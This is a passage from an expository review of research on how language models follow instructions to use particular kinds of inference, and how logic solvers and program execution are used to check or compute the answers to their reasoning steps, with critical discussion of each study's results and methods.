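Tan and colleagues also looked for signs of conflict outside the written reasoning. After each of the six open models answered, they asked it whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Among correct answers, the average was 0.71 for compliant responses and 0.69 for non-compliant ones. Among incorrect answers, it was 0.57 for compliant responses and 0.48 for non-compliant ones.

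Both differences were statistically significant but very small compared with the variation between responses (Cohen's d was 0.09 and 0.12, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). They also come from pooling models with different compliance rates. If the most compliant models were also the most confident, this alone could produce a gap.

Tan and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activations. The probes identified almost perfectly which type of inference the prompt asked for, even when the model went on to ignore the instruction, but they were less accurate at predicting whether the model would comply. The researchers conclude that the models usually represent the instruction and then reason in another way. This is plausible, but the three prompts use different words, so a probe could succeed by detecting the wording even if the model has no general concept of abduction.

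Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deduction, induction and abduction. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it may have recognised the dataset instead. When they removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

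They conclude that the whole separation came from format. But the dataset and the reasoning type were the same label in this experiment, so removing one also removed the other. The design therefore cannot separate format from reasoning, and the model may still represent each type distinctly. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem when they probe for the instructed type, because they paired every instruction with every dataset.

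Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction. The closest description matched the dataset's intended type only 42.5% of the time, which they interpret to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way across the datasets. The match rate may also be low because the measure is crude, relying on the similarity of two numerical representations of text, and because the science questions used for induction can require other types of inference.

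In a final experiment, Tan and colleagues tried to increase compliance by *steering*, which means changing a model's activations as it writes. They computed a steering vector v from pairs of compliant and non-compliant responses to the same question:

v = average of [h(q, compliant response) − h(q, non-compliant response)]

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and q is the question. The two responses in a pair had the same instruction and were either both correct or both incorrect, so that v would not simply capture differences in instruction or correctness. The researchers then added a multiple of v to four middle layers of Olmo 3 7B, the least compliant model.

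Steering raised compliance by up to 29% but had mixed effects on accuracy. On αNLI with the abduction prompt, accuracy fell as the steering became stronger, partly because the model stopped putting its answer in the required tags. With the other two prompts, accuracy fell at first and then rose. Steering away from compliance improved accuracy with all three prompts and made the model more likely to answer without reasoning. This fits Olmo's other results on αNLI, where it scored 60% when answering directly and 25% to 57% with the three reasoning prompts.

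Steering can also disturb a model without affecting the intended property. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B from one type towards another, the result did not differ significantly from the result of adding random vectors of the same size. The same random-vector control would help show whether the vector for Olmo acts specifically on compliance.

### Following a proof strategy

Even when deduction suits the question, a prompt can specify the order in which the model should make its deductions. Suppose the premises are that Rex is a terrier, that all terriers are dogs and that all dogs are mammals, and the question is whether Rex is a mammal. Programs that prove theorems use several strategies for such problems:

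- Forward chaining starts from the facts. Rex is a terrier, so he is a dog, so he is a mammal.
- Backward chaining starts from the question. Rex is a mammal if he is a dog, and he is a dog if he is a terrier, which the premises confirm.
- The magic set method works backwards to find the relevant facts and rules, and then forwards to draw the conclusion.

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether models could follow these strategies on up to 300 true-or-false PrOntoQA problems. The problems required one to three deductions and included irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world. A response counted as following the strategy if it contained all the necessary facts and rules in the prescribed order, even with other text in between. The researchers call following the strategy faithfulness, but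 it is a form of compliance. The table gives the share of correct answers that followed each strategy.

| Model | Forward chaining | Backward chaining | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 94% | 46% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.7% | 72% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97% | 68% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100% | 97% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The older models had trouble with backward chaining, but the reasoning models from 2025 followed every strategy tested almost perfectly. These rates are much higher than those Tan and colleagues reported, probably in part because all three strategies suit a deductive problem, so the model can follow the instruction and still solve the problem sensibly. The prompts were also far more detailed, at roughly 500 tokens including the problem, which likely helped. Another likely reason is that the table leaves out wrong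 answers, where a model may have been more likely to depart from the strategy.

The scoring method also affects the measured rate. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner reported that Claude 3 Opus seldom followed forward chaining, because it listed the rules before the facts. The later paper gives a rate of 96% for responses that appear to be the same, since their accuracy and average length match. Between the two papers, the researchers changed their scoring from a language-processing program to hand-written search patterns and manual review.

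A model could also benefit from a strategy without following it. GPT-4 was most accurate with the backward-chaining prompt, scoring 98.7%, compared with 94% when given a single worked example and no special strategy. Yet fewer than half of its correct answers with the backward-chaining prompt followed the prescribed order.

GPT-4 also answered 83% of the problems correctly when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, using an average of two tokens, so it often did not need a written proof. In their first study, *Steamroller Problems* (2024), McGinness and Baumgartner found little correlation between correct reasoning and correct answers in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model. They found weak to medium positive correlations in the models from 2024.

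### Choosing a strategy for each problem

If different problems suit different strategies, a model might do better by choosing a strategy for each one. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, tested this on two sets of deductive puzzles. In TruthQuest, each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which. ZebraLogic gives clues about the people, pets and other features of a row of houses.

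They wrote prompts for four strategies:

- Supposition following: assume that something is true and look for a contradiction.
- Chain construction: link statements into a sequence that leads to the conclusion.
- Compound strategy: combine statements into intermediate conclusions and build on them.
- Concatenation: join statements into one that carries the implications of each.

Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether 100 TruthQuest responses per prompt used the requested strategy. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, used supposition following in 88% of responses without being told to and in 99% when told. Prompting also raised its use of chain construction from 12% to 61%, the compound strategy from 12% to 81%, and concatenation from 17% to 55%. The prompts changed what the model wrote but barely changed its accuracy, as the table shows. R1-Distill is a 7-billion-parameter model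 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Puzzles and model | No strategy | Four strategy prompts | At least one of the four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest, Phi-4 | 47.2% | 45.1–49.0% | 82.9% |
| TruthQuest, R1-Distill | 63.4% | 61.4–63.0% | 90.1% |
| ZebraLogic, Phi-4 | 27.3% | 25.1–27.0% | 37.7% |
| ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 31.0–32.0% | 36.4% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical selector that picks a strategy with a correct answer whenever there is one. Zhang and colleagues report a potential gain of up to 40 percentage points. Across a whole dataset, the selector's largest gain over the best single prompt is 34 points, for Phi-4 on TruthQuest. Gains of 40 points or more appear only for Phi-4 on the hardest TruthQuest puzzles, which have six characters, and only over its two weakest prompts there (supposition following and no strategy).

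Much of this gain may come from having four attempts. If a model had a 47% chance of solving each puzzle and made four independent attempts with the same prompt, it would solve 1 − 0.53⁴ = 92% of puzzles at least once, more than the 82.9% in the table. Real attempts are not independent, because some puzzles are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. Zhang and colleagues sampled the prompt without a strategy four times per question, but they do not report how often at least one of those answers was correct, so it is unclear how much the choice of strategy contributes.

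Methods that choose among the four answers without access to the correct one recovered only part of the gain. On TruthQuest, the best of these methods raised accuracy over the best single prompt by 8 points for Phi-4 and 11 points for R1-Distill. On ZebraLogic, the gains were 1 to 2 points.

*TypedThinker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to types of inference, adding analogy to deduction, induction and abduction. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote ten solutions of each type to logic and mathematics problems, and some problems were solved with only one type. Chance could again explain part of this. If each attempt at a hard problem had a 2% chance of success whatever the type, ten attempts would succeed at least once 18% of the time, and exactly one of the four types would appear to work on about 40% of such problems.

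Models were poor at choosing a type of inference for themselves. When Wang and colleagues let the model choose one of the four types or none, it chose none more than 60% of the time. When it chose a type, it picked deduction over half the time, but deduction had worked for only 34% of those problems in the earlier sampling.

They therefore trained a separate model to predict which type of inference would work, and trained the reasoning model on its own successful solutions. With a vote over five answers, the full system raised Mistral's average accuracy from 38.8% to 42.2%. Removing either the separate model or the reasoning model's training reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks, so choosing the type accounts for only some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also note that one problem may need different types at different steps, which is possible in a system with a separate phase for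 each type but not with a single choice.

The selector was less useful for a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, without further training, on 100 questions from each benchmark. Accuracy was 5 points higher than with an ordinary vote over five answers on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, 1 point higher on both logic questions and competition mathematics, and 2 points lower on school mathematics. With samples this small, all four differences could be due to chance.

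## Checking deductive steps with logic software

A language model that checks a deduction can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Logic software applies fixed rules instead, but it accepts only formulas, so each step must first be translated from ordinary language. In most of the systems below, a language model translates the steps.

### How the check works

To test whether a deduction is valid, a program called a solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It takes the premises together with the denial of the conclusion and works out whether they could all be true at once. If they could not, the conclusion follows. For premises S and conclusion C:

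S ⊨ C exactly when S ∪ {¬C} is unsatisfiable

The two earlier arguments about graphite show both outcomes. In the valid one, the solver receives:

- Premise: ∀x (Carbon(x) → ¬Metal(x)), or "no form of carbon is a metal"
- Premise: Carbon(graphite), or "graphite is a form of carbon"
- Denial of the conclusion: Metal(graphite), or "graphite is a metal"

The premises imply that graphite is not a metal, which contradicts the last line, so the step passes. In the fallacious argument, the solver receives:

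- Premise: ∀x (Metal(x) → Conducts(x)), or "all metals conduct electricity"
- Premise: Conducts(graphite), or "graphite conducts electricity"
- Denial of the conclusion: ¬Metal(graphite), or "graphite is not a metal"

These three statements are compatible, since graphite could conduct electricity without being a metal, as it does in reality. The step is therefore invalid, and the solver can return this situation as a counterexample.

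A conclusion can fail this check and still be true. To test whether the premises contradict it, the solver can run a second query with the conclusion in place of its denial. Here that query finds no contradiction either, so the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

A bad deductive step can pass the check if its premises contradict each other. If the premises include both "graphite is a metal" and "graphite is not a metal", the solver will find a contradiction whatever the conclusion is, so it will accept even "graphite is a fish". *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) therefore first checks the premises alone for contradictions.

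The check works only for deduction, since a solver would reject even a well-supported abductive inference. It also does not confirm that a step uses the inference rule named in its label, a limitation Ansari and Liza note in their own procedure.

### Checks while the model is writing

LogicGuide, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts a model's conclusions before it writes them. The model first translates its assumptions into logic. When it is about to state a conclusion, the software works out which statements follow from those assumptions, and the model must choose one of them. If the assumptions are that Rex is a terrier and that all terriers are dogs, the model can write "Rex is a dog" but not "Rex is a cat".

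On PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and a set of syllogisms, LogicGuide raised the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA by up to 35%. It also greatly reduced *content effects*, in which prior beliefs about the subject interfere with judging an argument. After being trained on their own certified reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA did better on ReClor, a set of harder reasoning questions in ordinary language, even without the software.

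The model still chooses which valid statement to write. It may choose an irrelevant one, or a hint in the prompt may influence the choice. Restricting a model's output can also limit what it can work out. *CRANE* (2025) proves that this happens when the permitted format leaves no room for long reasoning, and proposes adding that room. LogicGuide is less prone to this problem because the model can write as many steps as it needs.

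Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, let the model write any step it likes but check it before the model goes on to the next. Each step lists its premises, any background assumptions and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas for Z3, a widely used solver. The step's score has two parts:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable, and the premises and assumptions are all compatible. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation keeps failing, and between 0 and 1 if the solver cannot decide. The weight λ sets the balance between the two scores.

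The system returns any step that scores below 0.8 to the model with a description of the fault. The chain's average score must also stay above 0.5. If all the permitted attempts fail, the system accepts the highest-scoring one and continues, so a finished chain can still contain invalid steps.

The researchers tested seven models on eight benchmarks. The table gives results for all questions combined, first for the same step format without checks and then with LogicTrack.

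| Model | Correct answers | Steps that failed the check | Correct answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 62.7% → 54.8% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 37.3% → 19.0% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 38.3% → 25.7% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 37.9% → 24.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |
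| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 47.4% → 30.7% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 42.1% → 26.9% | 23.8% → 41.4% |

Many more steps passed, but accuracy rose by less than 5 points for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Its result includes a perfect score on e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. That score looks doubtful because no other model exceeded 69% on e-SNLI. Without that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini still gained about 7 points.

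LogicTrack did not improve every result. With it, GPT-4o-mini's share of failed steps on LogiQA fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. Gemini's steps failed more often with LogicTrack on three of the eight benchmarks.

The method itself also accounts for part of the fall in failed steps, because the system selects steps with the same kind of check the researchers use to measure the result. A model may pass the check more often by writing steps that are easier to translate, even if its logic is no better.

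An experiment on SARA, a benchmark of tax-law questions, suggests that the solver's validity check contributes little to accuracy. With the full score, which combines this check with fidelity, GPT-4o-mini improved from 60% to 73% and Llama from 53% to 64%. With fidelity alone, they reached 71% and 64%. The check had a much larger effect on the steps, where GPT-4o-mini's failure rate was 37% with fidelity alone and 11% with both. Hu and colleagues do not report a version that rewrites steps without checking them, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from extra attempts.

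They also trained three small models on examples of faulty steps followed by corrections. Llama's accuracy rose to 68% without the solver, but on five of the eight benchmarks a larger share of its steps failed the check than before training.

### Checks on finished reasoning

*VeriCoT* checks a complete chain of thought written in ordinary language. It uses Z3 to test whether each step follows from what came before, contradicts it, or does neither. If a step does neither, a language model looks for extra premises in the question, a source document or common sense. The step passes if it follows once the compatible premises are added.

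In the paper's main example, a document says that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. One step in the chain of thought is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his birth year only once VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A later step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's rule, which has a higher age limit, and so does the conclusion that Charlie qualifies.

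The researchers write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the chain had said "at most 15". It should not, because the premise they give puts Charlie's age at 18 or less, which is compatible with 15 or less. The step would be unsupported but not contradictory, a difference that matters to anyone who uses the error message to correct the reasoning.

VeriCoT was tested on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for ProofWriter, SARA and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The accuracy figures for failed chains in the table are calculated from totals in the VeriCoT paper.

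| Dataset | Chains that passed | Accuracy when passed | Accuracy when failed | Chains that passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 60.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 33.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 25.2% |

On ProofWriter, whose artificial language is easy to translate into logic, passing the logic check is a strong sign that a chain's answer is correct. On BioASQ, passing says little about correctness, since chains that failed were right almost as often as those that passed. Without the search for missing premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed on any dataset, which shows that many premises go unstated in ordinary reasoning.

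The last column shows results after the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's feedback. More chains passed, but accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA and falling by 1.7 on ProofWriter. The added premises are another source of uncertainty. A language model judged 84% of the common-sense premises for SARA acceptable, and 93% of those for BioASQ.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, sort the steps of a finished chain into four types:

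- Compute steps contain a calculation, which a program repeats.
- Assume steps introduce a premise from the problem.
- Deduce steps draw a conclusion by a named rule.
- Conclude steps state the final answer.

VeryTrace has four options for justifying a deduce step. Modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", conjunction joins two true statements into one, and transitivity goes from x = y and y = z to x = z. The fourth, direct deduction, covers any step that fits none of these. A language model, rather than a solver, judges whether each deduce step follows from its premises by the named rule. So although VeryTrace checks arithmetic with fixed rules, its verdicts on deduction can be wrong in the same ways as any other language model's judgments.

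One model extracts the facts and conditions from the question alone, and then another translates the reasoning. The extraction comes first because a model that has already seen faulty reasoning might leave out a condition that the reasoning breaks. If the checks find an error, the original model receives a description of it and tries again, up to five times.

The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 30 competition mathematics problems, 300 robot route-planning tasks, and stories that require working out how two people are related. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer questions about its own response.

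| Method | Mathematics | Robot planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain of thought | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace's gain was only two problems in mathematics but much larger in planning, where a program can check many of the conditions, such as whether the robot enters a forbidden square. On the family stories, where almost everything depends on a model's judgement, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification. When the researchers replaced the mechanical checks with a model's judgement, success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%.

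Llama 3.3 70B also improved on planning, from 9% to 36%, but Qwen translated and checked for it, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice.

In a separate test on school mathematics solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

### When software computes the answer

LogicGuide, LogicTrack, VeriCoT and VeryTrace all leave the final answer to the model, so a hint that the written reasoning doesn't mention can still determine the answer, even if every step is valid. In a different design, software computes the answer from the written reasoning.

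Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the work into two stages. A language model translates the question into a chain that a program can run, such as Python code, and an interpreter or solver then runs it. Suppose the question is how many pencils are left if someone has 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5. The model might write:

1. pencils = 3 × 12
2. left = pencils − 5

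The program returns 31. If someone changes the 12 to 10, it returns 25. The question cannot affect the answer directly, because the program that produces the answer does not receive the question as input.

This method was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. The relative gain was 6.3% on mathematics word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relations. *Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic questions. The model writes formulas, and a solver derives the answer from them.

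The guarantee covers only the path from the chain to the answer, not why the model wrote that chain. If the prompt contains a hint that the answer is 25, the model could write "10" where the question says "12", and the program would return 25 without any mention of the hint. In the extreme case, the model could work out the answer internally and write only "left = 31" as its program. The answer would still depend on the chain, but the chain would not show how the model reached 31. The University of Pennsylvania's page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists making the translation stage more interpretable as a remaining challenge.

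Running the code doesn't check the comments the model writes beside it either. The interpreter ignores them, so they can misdescribe the calculation without changing the result.

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write their reasoning as a graph. Some nodes hold numbers from the question, others hold operations, and links show which results each operation uses. A program runs the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer. To keep the one-line shortcut out of their training examples, the researchers required the last node to be an operation instead of a number.

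The models learned first from examples and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded well-formed graphs, correct results and, in arithmetic, intermediate values that matched a reference solution. The table gives averages for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Trained on written solutions | Free-form reinforcement learning | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (altered school mathematics) | 24% | 8% | 35% |
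| iGSM (generated arithmetic problems) | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40% | 61% | 19% |
| EntailmentBank (science proofs) | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| ProofWriter | 48% | 10% | 61% |

For the last two benchmarks, the whole proof had to match the reference, which is why the scores on science proofs are so low. Graphs scored highest on every benchmark except MATH. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many MATH problems in training and could recall the written solutions. The format is another likely reason, since many competition problems don't reduce to a short series of arithmetic operations.

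GSM8K+ tests whether a model uses its own graph. The researchers kept the original problems but gave the arithmetic signs new meanings, stated in the prompt. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so 20 + 5 = 23. They also had the model write its own answer after the graph and rewarded it for matching the graph's result.

For Qwen3-4B, the program got the correct result from the graph 44.3% of the time, but the model's own answer was correct only 0.2% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, the model gave the answer to the original problem, as if the signs had not changed meaning. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model wrote a correct graph and then answered from memory.

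The model may instead have used its graph but ignored the new meanings of the signs, which would fit these figures at least as well. The altered problems keep the same graphs, so working through a correct graph with ordinary arithmetic also gives the original answer. This would explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.3%. To separate the two explanations, one could edit the graph and check whether the model's answer changes as ordinary arithmetic predicts. The researchers edited graphs, but they compared the answers only with results under the new meanings, so a score of zero was likely under either explanation.

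On the other benchmarks, the model's own answer matched the graph's result both before and after an edit in 40% of cases on MATH, 48% on iGSM and 52% on ProofWriter. So even models trained to write graphs often failed to follow them when no program computed the answer.

### Translation errors

A solver's guarantees apply only to the formulas, which may not match what the model wrote or what the question meant. Logic-LM's guarantee of faithfulness, for example, holds only if the translation into formulas is correct. The VeriCoT paper gives a similar warning about its system.

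Some translation errors are obvious because the solver cannot parse the formula. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Language Models can be Deductive Solvers* that any such error prevents a solver-based system from answering. Later systems reduce the problem by retrying the translation. VeriCoT makes up to three attempts, adding new terms to its logical vocabulary where necessary, before it marks a step as untranslatable.

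Errors that produce a readable formula with the wrong meaning are more serious, because the solver gives no warning. Ansari and Liza found one in a problem about a television programme called Wildfeed. The dataset's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a category, like "dog", but the translating model treated it as the name of an individual, like "Rex". The solver could not connect the individual to the category, so it rejected the statement that Wildfeed is a programme, even though this was given as a premise.

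A wrong translation can also let a bad step through. The translator may correct a mistake in the reasoning, and the solver then approves the corrected version rather than the original. Ansari and Liza told their translator, o3-mini, to translate each statement faithfully even if it looked wrong, and to leave the formula blank if the available vocabulary could not express it.

They then took 50 steps that had passed the check and compared each with its translation. The translation was faithful in 46 cases (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 97%). Three translations were stronger than the original, for example because "or" had become "one or the other but not both". If the stronger statement follows from the premises, so does the original, but a later step might rely on the part the translator added. The remaining translation changed the meaning and may have caused an invalid step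 to pass.

With an error rate of 8% per step, the chance that all six steps of a chain are translated faithfully is 0.92⁶, or 61%, if errors are independent. The error rate could well be higher for ordinary text, because o3-mini had formulas for the premises to work from.

Even the reference formulas in datasets can be unreliable. Ansari and Liza used problems from FOLIO, a dataset that supplies formulas for its premises and conclusions. The formulas failed to support the official answer in 354 of the 763 problems that had a definite answer and readable formulas. The causes included inconsistent symbol names and conclusions that used a term missing from the premises. A person would hardly notice such slips, but a solver treats two spellings of a name as different symbols.

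### How often human steps fail the check

It would be unfair to hold a model's reasoning to a higher standard than a careful person's, so human derivations are a useful baseline. P-FOLIO adds human-written derivations to the FOLIO problems. Each step states a conclusion, the premises or earlier steps it uses, and a rule of inference. Ansari and Liza excluded problems with faulty formulas, which left 386 derivations with 1,514 steps. They could check 1,305 of these steps with Z3.

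Of these, 1,075 (82%) followed from the premises that the writer had cited, and 230 did not. The researchers then checked the 230 failures again with all the original premises available:

| Result of the second check | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Does not follow: human reasoning error | 21 |
| Does not follow: translation error | 11 |
| Does not follow: error in the dataset's formulas | 7 |

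Most of the failures were therefore citation errors. In one problem, the premises are that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician and that he was a member of two parliaments. The writer correctly concluded that some German politician was a member of both, but cited only the premise about the parliaments.

Real mistakes in reasoning were much rarer, at 21 of the 1,305 steps, or 1.6%. In one, the premise was that a Harry Styles song does not fit all three of these descriptions: it is classical music, Max listens to it, and it is from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song is not from the 12th century. That is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premise only requires at least one of the descriptions to be false.

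Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52%) passed every check. Some failed because a step referred to a missing earlier step or because the available terms could not express the step, so the pass rate does not measure how well people reason. When a model's reasoning disagrees with a human reference, the error may be in the reference.

When a format requires a model to name its premises, a solver given only the cited premises will reject many correct steps with incomplete citations. A second check with all the premises can separate these steps from bad reasoning. The solver will not catch a valid step that cites too many premises, because extra premises never make a valid deduction invalid. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a trained Qwen model cites all 18 premises of a problem for its first step, although the conclusion needs only a few of them. A limit of two premises would prevent this. A solver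 could also remove each premise in turn and repeat the check to find which ones the step needs.

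## What supports an inductive or abductive step

Even the best inductive or abductive step is deductively invalid, so a checker needs another standard to separate good steps from bad ones. A deductive solver would reject the nurse's guess that a power cut spoiled the vaccine, however good the evidence for it.

### Four standards

The first standard is fit, which means the hypothesis should explain every observation. Many hypotheses usually meet this standard, so the second is to prefer the simplest. The third is to compare the hypothesis with its rivals, and the fourth is to test it on cases that weren't used to form it.

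Some invented figures for the clinic show how the last two work. Suppose the power fails on 2% of nights and someone leaves the fridge door open on 4%. Either would certainly spoil the vaccine, and nothing else could. Both hypotheses fit perfectly, but the open door is twice as probable. The nurse then finds that the fridge clock has reset, which happens in 90% of power cuts and on 1% of other nights. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a power cut against an open door:

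new odds = old odds × (chance of a reset after a power cut / chance of a reset otherwise)

new odds = 1/2 × 0.90/0.01 = 45

The power cut is now 45 times as probable as the open door, although the original step's two premises have not changed. Validity depends only on a step's premises and conclusion, but abductive support also depends on the other possible explanations of the observation and how common they are. A checker that reads only the two cited premises cannot assess that support. Hiding the rest of the text helped models check deductions, but it could make them worse at checking abductions.

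### Fit and simplicity

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) measured the fit and simplicity of models' explanations separately. They generated small invented worlds with facts such as "every gergit is a dalpist" and "Sharon is a gergit", hid some of the facts, and gave models observations that the hidden facts would explain. Finding a hidden property of a category requires induction, and finding which category an individual belongs to requires abduction. Finding that one category belongs to another requires both.

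An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. A third score measures simplicity by how often the proofs of the observations use each hypothesis:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hidden fact

The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained. One example with real animals has three hidden facts, including "all rodents are mammals", and the proofs use each one three times. A clumsier answer has separate rules for rats and squirrels and adds that all cats are hairy. The proofs use its five hypotheses 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2. Dividing this by the hidden facts' average of 3 gives a quality score of 0.67. Human judges' choices matched this score on 79% of questions, compared with 51% for a rule based on length.

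With one hidden fact and one level of categories, all the models tested this way were more than 80% accurate on both measures. With several hidden facts, adding a second level cut the accuracy of nearly all of them from above 80% to below 50%. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better and often came close to perfect weak accuracy in simpler worlds, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

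Weak accuracy is an easy standard to meet, because an answer can pass by repeating the observations, as models sometimes did. Simplicity rules out such answers but does not always distinguish between the rest. In one of the paper's examples, Sharon, Raymond and Nicole are all gergits, and all three are "moderate". The hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate, but the broader rule "every dalpist is moderate" explains the same observations. Both rules get the same quality score. The rule about gergits is the safer induction, since nobody has observed whether the other dalpists are moderate, so a measure of inductive support must also account for how far a rule extends beyond the observed cases.

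### Hidden rules in games

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that written reasoning can make a model worse at induction, even though it gives the model room to list cases and test candidate rules against them. They showed eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with partly hidden rules, and asked the models to state the rules. In chess, half the types of piece moved in fairly ordinary ways and half followed special rules, such as moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The prompt told the models not to write "perhaps" or "it might be", so they had to present every induction as certain.

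Most models found the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On the special chess rules, GPT-4o averaged 41% and the reasoning model o3 averaged 17%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 31%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14% in the version used for the main experiment and 17% in a later release.

The models in these comparisons differ in more than whether they reason. The R1 in the main experiment had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than V3. Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o itself to think step by step, and its average barely changed. But they told it to extract the rule first and then explain the reasoning. A model that followed this order would have settled on its rule before it wrote any reasoning, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning first.

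To explain the failures, they treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. At each step the model asks itself a sub-question and moves its belief towards the answer:

eₖ = (1 − γαₖ) eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

Here eₖ is the error after step k, αₖ measures how well the sub-question targets what the model still has wrong, εₖ is random error in the answer, and γ is the weight the model gives that answer. Failure has three sources: a badly chosen sub-question, a wrong answer to a good one, and stopping at the wrong time.

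They also claim to prove that error always falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, but their own formula contradicts this when every step has the same weight and is equally well targeted. With ρ = 1 − γα, the expected squared error after N steps can be rewritten as:

E(N) = F + (b − F) ρ²ᴺ

The starting error is b, and F is a fixed level that depends on the noise. For positive α, ρ²ᴺ shrinks at every step, so each step brings the error closer to F. If b is 100, F is 20 and ρ² is 0.5, the error falls from 100 to 60, then 40, then 30. Long reasoning may still do harm in practice, but this theorem does not show that it must.

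Wrong answers to sub-questions made up 79% to 95% of three reasoning models' failures in every game. The most common of these errors was unnecessary arithmetic. One model noted a chess move of 2 squares in one direction and 11 in the other, but concluded that the piece could go anywhere within a distance of about 8. Checking that conclusion against the move, which covers a distance of more than 11, would have exposed the error.

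Jin and colleagues tried three remedies: a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing candidate rules and verifying them; a guided example of careful reasoning about patterns; and a 1,000-token limit that discouraged long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on the six special chess rules.

| Model | No remedy | Template | Guided example | Token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
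| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| QwQ | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

The template comes closest to the standards for a good induction, since it has the model list rival rules and check each one, but it added only 2 to 5 points. The guided example added 14 to 28 points. It also included the line "there's no need for math here", which is a clue to the answer in chess, so some of the gain may come from that clue rather than from better-supported steps.

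### Deductive habits in abductive tasks

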